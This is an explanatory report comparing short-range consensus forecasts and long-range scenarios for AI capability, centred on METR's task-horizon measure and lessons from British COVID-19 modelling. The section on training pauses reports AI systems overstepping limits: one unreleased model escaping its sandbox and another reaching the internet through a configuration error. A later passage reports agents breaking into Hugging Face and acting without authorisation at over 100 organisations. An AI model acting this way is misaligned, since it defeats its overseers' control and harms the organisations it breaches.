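# Short-range consensus forecasts and long-range scenarios for AI capability and harm

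## What forecasts, projections and scenarios each claim

Advisers who help governments and companies prepare for advances in artificial intelligence (AI) usually give them a consensus forecast for the near future and a set of scenarios for the years beyond. A consensus forecast combines the answers of several people or models into a single estimate. Each scenario describes one way that events could go, usually without a probability. Both methods were used in other fields first. Climate scientists have worked with scenarios for decades, and the scientists who advised the British government on COVID-19 issued forecasts and scenarios side by side. Much of what is known about how the methods work and fail comes from those two fields.

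A forecast and a scenario can look alike on a graph, where both may appear as a rising line with a band around it. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what would show each to be wrong.

### One test for four kinds of statement

A forecast states what will probably happen, with a probability or an interval, and someone can later score it. One score is rarely enough to judge a forecaster. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, that is weak evidence of a mistake, because three in ten such events should fail to happen. But if the forecaster gives a hundred events a 70% chance each and only 40 occur, the forecaster has poor calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen. Scoring takes longer with a longer forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast or scenario extends.

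A projection is a statement of what follows if stated assumptions hold, for example that a current trend continues and policy does not change. It was wrong if the assumptions held and the result did not follow. If the assumptions failed, the outcome is no evidence either way. This shelters projections rather more than is comfortable, since policy nearly always changes and a modeller can nearly always point to a broken assumption. A reader can get round this by asking whether the modeller expects the assumptions to hold. A modeller who does has in effect made a forecast. (The term consensus forecast covers combined projections as well as combined forecasts, which is convenient but does not help with the confusion.)

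A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, built from chosen assumptions and usually given no probability. No outcome can refute it, because it is presented only as something that could happen. A critic has to show that its parts contradict each other or that the whole is impossible. A set of scenarios varies several critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. The range from the mildest to the most extreme result is the scenario spread. A set is easier to fault than a single scenario, because it fails its users if the actual outcome falls outside that spread.

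Leaving probabilities out of a set of scenarios is easiest to justify under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Planners can still use the scenarios to stress-test a plan by checking how it performs in each one. They can also choose signposts in advance, which are observations that would show which scenario the world is moving towards.

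A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario chosen for planning. It is neither the most likely outcome nor the worst possible one, so a mild outcome is not evidence against it. The planners made a mistake if the scenario was never plausible, or if they passed over a clearly worse one that was about as plausible. Whether they made either mistake depends on what people could have known at the time, so a reasonable worst case is harder to check than a forecast.

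### What the task horizon measures

The most discussed number in AI forecasting is the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This report uses the shorter name "task horizon" for the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

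METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark as passed or failed. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, for instance, and training an image model that withstands deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks against the clock and estimates the length of the others. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, analysts fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance *p* of success on a task of length *t* is

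$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% task horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% task horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons can be very far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR put the 50% task horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% task horizon at a little over one hour. A β of about 0.6 produces a gap of that size.

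The 50% figure may matter to someone who can easily check the work and discard failures. Someone who cannot will want 80% reliability or far more, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) mentions tasks that are worth automating only at 98% or above. METR has no figure for that level of reliability. It would need roughly 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length to fit a 99% time horizon. A 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as METR tests new models, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

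The task horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can do, not how long it can work unattended. On tasks they can do, AI systems are usually several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker. The figure for software does not apply to other kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to fields including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the task horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

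In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. Of the 228 tasks, only five take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and none takes more than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an analyst needs some tasks that the model mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the fitted curve depends heavily on its few odd failures on easy tasks. METR demonstrated this on Claude Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% task horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply.

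The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the 228-task suite, has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new evaluations in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 16-hour warning applies to the older suite, and adding more long tasks should raise the limit.

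METR's trend is more reliable than any single estimate of a task horizon. The trend is usually summarized by its doubling time, the time it takes the task horizon to double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the task horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes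 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Four sentences about the task horizon

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts the longest 50% task horizon that METR will have measured by the end of 2026. It gives a median of 24 hours and a 60% probability that the horizon will lie between about 15 and 40 hours. The forecast has a date, a quantity and an interval, but scoring it cleanly also requires a named task suite. Nearly all of the interval lies above 16 hours, where METR's older suite could not reliably distinguish 20 hours from 60. If METR uses its newer suite for the final measurement, the test will have changed since the forecast was made. Such a change can affect the result substantially, as METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% when it last revised the suite.

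One projection of the same quantity is that if the 50% task horizon keeps doubling every 196 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach 167 hours, a working month, early in 2028. The date follows arithmetically from the starting point and the doubling time, so all the doubt is in those two numbers. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days for the period since 2024. With 89 days, the horizon would reach a working month in January 2027. An error by a factor of 2.3 in the starting point would move the slower date by about eight months, so the choice of trend matters more here than the measurement error. Because both projections are conditional, a change in the doubling time would not refute them, though it would refute a forecast that the doubling time would stay constant.

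A scenario needs a story. One might describe a 2030 in which the task horizon has stayed at one working week for two years, because developers never found a way to train models on work that no program can mark, and companies use AI heavily for software but little elsewhere. The assumption about training is worth taking seriously: Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, training by reward for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If the task horizon passes one working month in 2028, this scenario will not have come true, but its author will not have made an error. The set of scenarios will have failed its users, however, if no other scenario in it had a longer task horizon, because the outcome fell outside the scenario spread.

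An example of a reasonable worst case is that planners should be ready for a 50% task horizon of a working year by the end of 2027, which is roughly where an 89-day doubling time leads from the same starting point. Someone who makes this claim need not think it likely, but they do have to defend it as plausible and explain what is bad about it, since a long task horizon is not harmful by itself.

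### SPI-M-O and its counterparts in AI

The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational sub-group (SPI-M-O) advised the British government on the course of COVID-19 and reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Every week it combined the results of several models into a consensus projection for the next few weeks. Separately, it prepared planning scenarios for the months beyond.

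The notice accompanying SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 14 October 2020* (2020) describes them as "not forecasts or predictions". The modellers used only the trends and data available at the time and left out seasonal effects and future changes in policy or behaviour. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections explainer, 31 October 2020* (2020) also warns that the projections might not yet reflect changes in transmission over the previous two to three weeks. England went into a national lockdown on 5 November 2020, about three weeks after the mid-October projections. If hospital admissions later fell short of the projected path, that would not mean the modellers had made a mistake, because the projections assumed that policy would not change.

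The longer-term scenarios carried a similar disclaimer, which SPI-M-O repeated for the medium-term scenarios in its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 5 May 2021* (2021). SPI-M-O also stated that reasonable worst-case scenarios do not cover the full range of possible outcomes and have no likelihood attached to them. The British government therefore had near-term figures that SPI-M-O declined to call a forecast, and a planning scenario with no probability. These descriptions were accurate, but officials had to decide for themselves how far to believe the numbers.

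No single body does SPI-M-O's job for AI. Panels of experts and experienced forecasters give probabilities for the near term. Analysts also extend measured trends, such as METR's, a few months or years ahead. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published longer-term scenarios for AI in 2030. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published five scenarios for the same year in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which are meant to help policymakers test their assumptions and find policies that work in different futures.

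### Capability and harm

SPI-M-O had a major advantage over anyone forecasting AI because it forecast hospital admissions and deaths, which are harms that officials counted daily. The task horizon measures a capability, or what a system can do under set conditions, rather than a loss that somebody suffers. A forecast of the capability can be good even when the forecast of the harm is bad or missing.

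Even the step from a test to ordinary work is uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeeded at 23% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. By that estimate, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most, well short of the 12 hours that METR measured for a model released in February. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that extrapolations of METR's measure greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of judging success differ. Still, his criticism seems right for anyone who reads the task horizon as a forecast of performance at work. It applies less to METR, which says that its tasks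 are cleaner than most paid work.

There are more steps between capability and harm, and most of them depend on people. For a criminal to break into a company's network using a model, the criminal must get access to the model and get past its safeguards, the company must have a weakness that the model can find, and the defenders must fail to notice in time. The defenders may be using the same model to look for weaknesses, in which case a longer task horizon could reduce the damage.

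A system that fails one time in five is too unreliable for a hospital but can still be useful to a burglar, who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. But GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests that attempts are far from independent. It failed every time on a third of the tasks near its limit, and repeating those tasks would have gained an attacker little. Forecasting harm also requires estimates of how often attackers try, which targets they choose and how well the defences work, none of which the task horizon measures.

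## Deciding how far ahead a forecast can be used

SPI-M-O ended its consensus projections at six weeks and used scenarios for anything later. It chose that limit because people who catch COVID-19 do not reach hospital until a week or more after infection, and those who die usually do so some weeks after infection. Most of the next fortnight's hospital patients therefore already have the virus, and new government measures cannot prevent those infections.

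### Three weeks and six weeks

SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (31 October 2020) explains why epidemic projections become less useful further ahead. For the first three weeks, infections that have already happened determine much of the outcome. By six weeks, the outcome also reflects any recent measures, whose effect is still unknown. Beyond six weeks the models are "quantitatively very uncertain", and SPI-M-O considered longer projections useful only as scenarios.

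The exact limit depends on the outcome being forecast. According to SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020), a new measure takes one to two weeks to affect hospital admissions and three to four weeks to affect deaths. Forecasters using the same models and data can therefore forecast deaths about two weeks further ahead than admissions.

Disagreement between models also limits how far ahead the projections can be used. In late September, SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2020) showed each modelling group's results separately at two, four and six weeks. The groups gave similar figures at first and then moved apart, partly because different data sources showed different trends and partly because small differences in growth rates compound. If admissions double every 10 days in one model and every 14 days in another, two projections that start from the same number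 differ by about a third after two weeks, by a factor of 2.3 after six weeks and by a factor of 37 after six months.

The later figures are no easier to forecast in a real epidemic, which would stop doubling well before six months as the virus ran out of people to infect. In SPI-M-O's winter scenarios, deaths peaked in December at about 2,000 a day, and the timing and size of the peak were very sensitive to the assumptions. One assumption was that the government would add no measures to those in place in early October, but it brought in a new system of local restrictions before SPI-M-O wrote up the results.

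### What is already settled in AI

A model that a developer has trained but not released is the nearest thing in AI to an infection that has already happened. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to data on such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. None was public when METR reported on 5 November, so the oldest had gone unreleased for at least three months. A developer with such models can forecast its next few months of releases from test results, without relying on a trend.

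Outsiders cannot do this, because they may not know what is already settled inside a company. When Anthropic released its Haiku 5.5 model, it said its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR estimated 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models METR had included. METR's readers could not check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

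Chips and data centres make some things predictable further ahead. A developer can start training runs now on chips it already has, and the resulting models may reach the public in six months to a year. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so a large share of the computing power available in late 2027 is probably under construction or on order by late 2026.

Knowing which data centres are under construction helps rule things out, since nobody can train a model in a data centre that does not exist yet, but it does not give a year's warning of what AI systems will be able to do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, although it considered that figure very uncertain. An analyst who had known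 about every chip delivery that year would still have missed the speed-up.

METR also looked for obstacles that might slow progress over the following 12 months and found no evidence of major ones in algorithms, computing power or data. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

### How quickly two projections separate

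Beyond the models that already exist, forecasters mostly have to extend a trend, and they disagree about which one. METR (2026) gives doubling times for the 50% task horizon of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier suite, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the revised suite shortened both by about a fifth.

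If two projections start from the same value and have doubling times *d₁* and *d₂*, with *d₁* the shorter, then after a time *t* they differ by a factor of

$$2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{d_1}-\frac{1}{d_2}\right)}$$

The starting value cancels out, so measuring today's task horizon more accurately would not slow the separation. The table below is simple arithmetic starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour task horizon in February 2026, not a forecast by METR or anyone else.

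| Time after February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 hours | 17 hours | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 23 hours | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 206 hours | 44 hours | 4.7 |
| 24 months | 3,500 hours | 160 hours | 22 |
| End of 2030 | 14 million hours | 6,700 hours | 2,000 |

The two projections differ by a factor of 2 after a little over five months and by a factor of 10 after about 18 months. By the end of 2030, the slower trend reaches a little over three working years and the faster one nearly 7,000. Even the ratio between them is unstable that far ahead, since lengthening the slower trend's doubling time from 196 to 207 days raises the ratio from about 2,000 to about 2,800.

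Most of this spread comes from the choice of period. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times shifted the doubling time by less than 10%. If that were the only uncertainty, projections based on 89 and 98 days would take more than two and a half years to differ by a factor of 2. He could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time. Even within one period, the uncertainty can be large. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and projections from its two ends differ by a factor of 2 after about ten and a half months. METR's January table has no interval for the 89-day figure.

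There is reason to distrust the fastest trend, because some of the rapid growth since 2024 may reflect the tasks more than the models. GPT-4o, a leading model that year, had a task horizon of about five minutes on METR's revised suite, so a trend that begins in 2024 starts inside Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

The newest evidence is less favourable to that view. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal also writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks of about a working week. For a model released seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, the 89-day trend predicts a task length of about 63 hours and the 196-day trend about 25, so a result near 40 hours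 does not clearly favour either. This evidence is second-hand and from a different task suite, and "about a working week" is a loose figure. Still, a doubling time of 110 days is much closer to 89 than to 196. If the true figure lies between 89 and 110 days, projections from the two ends of that range take about 15 months to differ by a factor of 2, and differ by a factor of about 14 at the end of 2030.

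All of this assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, which it may not. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a projection that failed within five months of its last data point. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the team had projected that the length of task models can complete without first writing out their reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested GPT-6 Astra and estimated 15 to 40 minutes. Because the model came close to the limit of what their tasks could measure, they allowed for anything from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the projection for 2028.

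Growth could also slow down, and past data are a poor guide to when. METR does not fit a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing in the task horizon. When all the data come from the rising part of such a curve, small differences in them also produce very different estimates of the ceiling. British modellers had a similar difficulty with the winter peak, although they at least knew that infections would eventually slow as fewer people were left to infect.

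### Pauses in a trend

A projection also assumes that policy will not change. For AI, this includes the policies of a few companies. SPI-M-O (2020) warned that its projections were particularly uncertain "during periods of transition", such as when the government introduced or relaxed significant measures. AI development went through such a period between August and October 2026.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training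 its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

An 11-day pause is short compared with any of METR's doubling times. If a pause of *p* days stops growth completely, it lowers every later value on the trend by a factor of 2^(*p*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 89 days, an 11-day pause lowers the projected task horizon by about 8%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of a single model. The real effect was probably smaller, because other developers kept training. METR estimates that, despite the pause, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. METR cautions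 that this estimate rests on tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

In September, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that training would resume so soon. A six-month halt across the industry would have cut the projected task horizon by about three-quarters. Forecasters had almost no record of earlier pauses to help them estimate the length of this one, so the honest approach was to give two projections, one assuming a short pause and the other a long one.

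A shelved release can also break a trend, because METR publishes task horizons only for public models. Its chart can then show a slowdown even if the developer's research has not slowed. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, after internal safety tests, had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The gap in this case was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November, when the blogger thezvi reviewed it in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

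A coordinated slowdown would matter much more than any of these pauses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Forecasters cannot estimate the effect of such an agreement from past data, because developers have never made one. They would do better to treat it as a scenario than to include an unstated guess about it in a trend projection.

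### A rule for the changeover

A planner can find the changeover point by estimating two lengths of time. One is the lag, the shortest time in which a decision made today could change the outcome. The other is the spread limit, the time it takes for reasonable projections to differ by more than the planner can tolerate. If the planner can tolerate a factor of *K*, the spread limit is

$$t = \frac{\log_2 K}{\frac{1}{d_1}-\frac{1}{d_2}}$$

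Forecasts with probabilities are suitable up to the lag, and projections are suitable between the lag and the spread limit. Each projection should state the policy it assumes and have a second version for the most likely change in policy. After the spread limit, scenarios are suitable, and they can assume several rates of progress side by side, as the OECD's do for 2030. If the spread limit comes before the lag, the change to scenarios should happen at the spread limit, unless the forecasters have a tested record of accuracy further ahead. SPI-M-O's three weeks correspond roughly to the lag and its six weeks to the spread limit, although it did not put its reasoning in this general form.

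The right value of *K* depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to let a model do two-day jobs unsupervised can hardly accept more than a factor of 2, so it can use METR's 89-day and 196-day trends for about five months. Someone designing tests for future models might accept a factor of 10 if the tests include tasks of very different lengths, and could use the same trends for 18 months.

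For benchmark scores, the lag is about three months if Anthropic's unreleased models are typical. Developers can make real forecasts over that period, while outsiders mostly have to extrapolate from trends. The test must also still be able to distinguish between models on the target date. A maximum score limits how far projections can diverge, but once models reach it, their scores no longer show which is more capable.

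Forecasts of adoption need adoption data, because use at work can follow a different path from benchmark results. Naam points out that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Performance also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $780,000 a day for each researcher, so this trend can be extrapolated for a month or two at most. The share of firms that use AI at all is probably easier to forecast, because contracts, budgets and staff training change slowly and the share cannot pass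 100%. A forecast of that share may stay useful for a year or more.

Planners usually have to switch from forecasts to scenarios earliest when they are considering harm. COVID-19 takes time to make people ill, but a criminal can misuse a model on the day of its release, so there may be no lag between release and harm. The counts a forecast starts from are also unreliable. Reporting delays forced British officials to revise recent COVID-19 death counts upwards, sometimes significantly, and the delays in AI can be longer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a wider review of its models' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A forecast made in August would have left out any of those incidents that OpenAI had not yet found. Where officials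 count a common harm every month, as they might with fraud, a forecast may still be useful for a few months. Rare and severe harms provide no series of counts to extend, so planners need scenarios for them from the start.

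## Combining forecasts into a short-range consensus

To make a short-range consensus forecast, advisers first write a question that someone can later settle. No formula for combining forecasts can make up for a badly written question. They then collect a best guess and a range of outcomes from each forecaster and combine the answers, which is the step that involves most of the mathematics. Finally, they check the result and publish it along with the forecasters' disagreements.

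### Writing the question and collecting answers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts who took part were computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

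Despite careful vetting, the team had to discard a question about AI use in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. The paper also misreported a result from the first survey, which asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" should answer 23% for "rapid", while seeing no chance that it will be the panel's most common choice. Readers discussed the error in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

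The organisers also need to ask for more than a best guess. Two forecasters may both expect a task horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, but only one of them would be very surprised by 40 hours. For most quantities, LEAP therefore asks each panelist for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. A panelist who gives 10 hours as the 25th percentile thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a value below 10. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts, lets users build a whole probability curve from up to five overlapping humps.

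Forecasters should have a reason to report what they really think. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so honesty pays. The percentile questions use a lopsided penalty to the same end. For a 25th percentile, an answer that turns out too high costs three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Prizes can undo this. If only the top few forecasters win money, each of them has a reason to give extreme answers and hope to be lucky.

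### Combining probabilities

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% that a company will release a certain model by March. The mean probability is 70%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Their product is 14, and the cube root of 14 is 2.41, which converts back to a probability of about 71%.

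Some analysts then raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. They call this extremizing, or sharpening. For *n* forecasters with odds *o₁* to *oₙ* and a sharpening power *a*, the pooled odds are

$$O = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \cdots \times o_n)^{a/n}$$

The table applies these rules to the three forecasters and to a pair who disagree about an unlikely event.

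| Rule | 60%, 70% and 80% | 1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 70% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds (*a* = 1) | 71% | 3.2% |
| Sharpened, *a* = 1.5 | 79% | 0.6% |
| Sharpened, *a* = √3 | 82% | 0.3% |
| Sharpened, *a* = number of forecasters | 93% | 0.1% |

The choice between the two averages matters a good deal for rare events but hardly at all for probabilities in the middle of the scale. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple mean, using the example of two experts who give 1% and 10%. The mean is exactly right if one of the two experts is correct and nobody can tell which. But it barely responds to strong evidence against an event. If the expert at 1% has inside knowledge and lowers her estimate to 0.01%, the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.0%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 0.3%.

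The case for sharpening depends on where the forecasters got their information. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, starts with three forecasts of 75% and argues that the combined forecast should probably be higher. If all three people began at even odds and each found a separate piece of evidence that tripled the odds, someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds by 27 and arrive at 96%. If they had all read the same news article, they would share one piece of evidence and the answer would still be 75%. The right power to raise the odds to therefore lies between 1, when the evidence is identical, and the number of forecasters, when it is entirely separate. According to *Extremizing with the logistic model*, Neyman and Roughgarden derived a rule whose power is roughly √3, or 1.7.

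Sharpening is justified when a group has been underconfident in the past, so that events it rated at 70% happened 80% of the time, or when its members clearly hold different information. Without either kind of evidence, sharpening is a guess. A group's record can also go out of date, because forecasters who learn that they have been underconfident may correct for it themselves. An analyst who keeps sharpening will then make the forecasts too extreme.

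Sharpening away from 50% can also mislead for rare harms, because it assumes that the forecasters started from 50%. Suppose a type of AI accident happens in 2% of years, and two forecasters, using separate evidence, each raise their estimate for next year to 10%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.4, so together their evidence implies a probability of about 38%. The rule in the table's last row would instead lower the estimate to 1.2%, because it treats each 10% as evidence against the accident.

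### Combining intervals

Forecasts of a quantity are harder to combine. Suppose two forecasters predict the task horizon of a model that METR is about to test. One predicts 3 hours and the other 8, and each puts 90% of their probability within about 50 minutes of their own estimate.

An analyst can average the probabilities that the two assign to each value. The combined curve then has one peak at 3 hours, another at 8 and almost nothing in between. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool, or a mixture. Alternatively, the analyst can average the percentiles: the two 5th percentiles, the two medians and so on. The result is a single narrow peak at 5.5 hours, with a 90% interval from about 4.7 to 6.3. If both forecasts are bell curves, the mixture gives a probability of about 0.1% to a value between 4.5 and 6.5 hours. Averaging percentiles gives that same range 95%. (Averaging on a logarithmic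 scale, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling, moves the peak to 4.9 hours but does not solve the problem.)

A forecast of 5.5 hours can be reasonable even though neither forecaster believes it. If both used the same method on small, noisy samples, the truth may well lie between their estimates. But if they disagree about whether the model has a new training technique, both have ruled out values around 5.5 hours. The same applies to METR's trends. Someone who trusts the 196-day doubling time expects a task horizon of 44 hours in February 2027, and someone who trusts the 89-day doubling time expects 206 hours, so a narrow forecast centred on the average of 125 hours would misrepresent both views.

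Yu, Taylor and Meng point out in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that mixtures can spread the probability too widely and that averaging percentiles gives a narrower result. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Ranjan and Gneiting showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. For a planner, an interval that is somewhat too wide is usually a less serious mistake than one that is too narrow, because it leads to unnecessary preparation rather than surprise. A mixture is therefore the safer default where forecasters disagree about how the world works.

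The variance of an equally weighted mixture splits neatly into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each forecast} + \text{variance between their centres}$$

In the example, disagreement between the centres accounts for about 96% of the total variance. When disagreement is the main source, as it is here, the organisers can look for the assumption that divides the forecasters. If most of the variance lies within each forecast instead, the forecasters broadly agree on how uncertain they are, and further discussion is unlikely to narrow the result.

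### How well the British consensus worked

The British COVID-19 projections are a good test of combining forecasts because officials kept daily counts of the outcomes. SPI-M-O began the weekly projections in 2020 and from early 2021 produced them with a modelling group that became part of the UK Health Security Agency. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and checks the projections made between November 2021 and December 2022.

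Each modelling team submitted 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th in steps of five. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each set and, if they had at least three models, combined the curves as a mixture with equal weights. They rejected a model only if it contained a clear error or its behaviour made no epidemiological sense. Some models divided the population into groups, some simulated individual people, and some extended patterns in the data without representing how the disease spreads.

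Because the projections assumed unchanged policy, scoring them as forecasts is not entirely fair. England had almost no legal restrictions during most of the period, however, and Manley and colleagues considered the difference minimal. They used a score that charges for both wide intervals and misses. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, the charge is

$$(u-l) + 20\,(l-y)\ \text{if } y<l, \qquad (u-l) + 20\,(y-u)\ \text{if } y>u$$

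and just the width *u* − *l* if the outcome falls inside. A team that projects 800 to 1,200 daily admissions is charged 400 if it is right but 1,400 if the outcome is 1,250. A more cautious team that projects 700 to 1,300 is charged 600 in both cases.

The combined projection was often not the best in a given week, but no single model beat it consistently. Over the whole period, only one model had a better median score, and every model's worst week was worse than the combined projection's. The combined intervals were among the widest, and overall they came closest to containing the outcome as often as they should have. The teams with the narrowest intervals missed the outcome most often. For hospital admissions, coverage was best about seven days ahead. For deaths, the combined intervals were too wide and contained the outcome more often than they should have.

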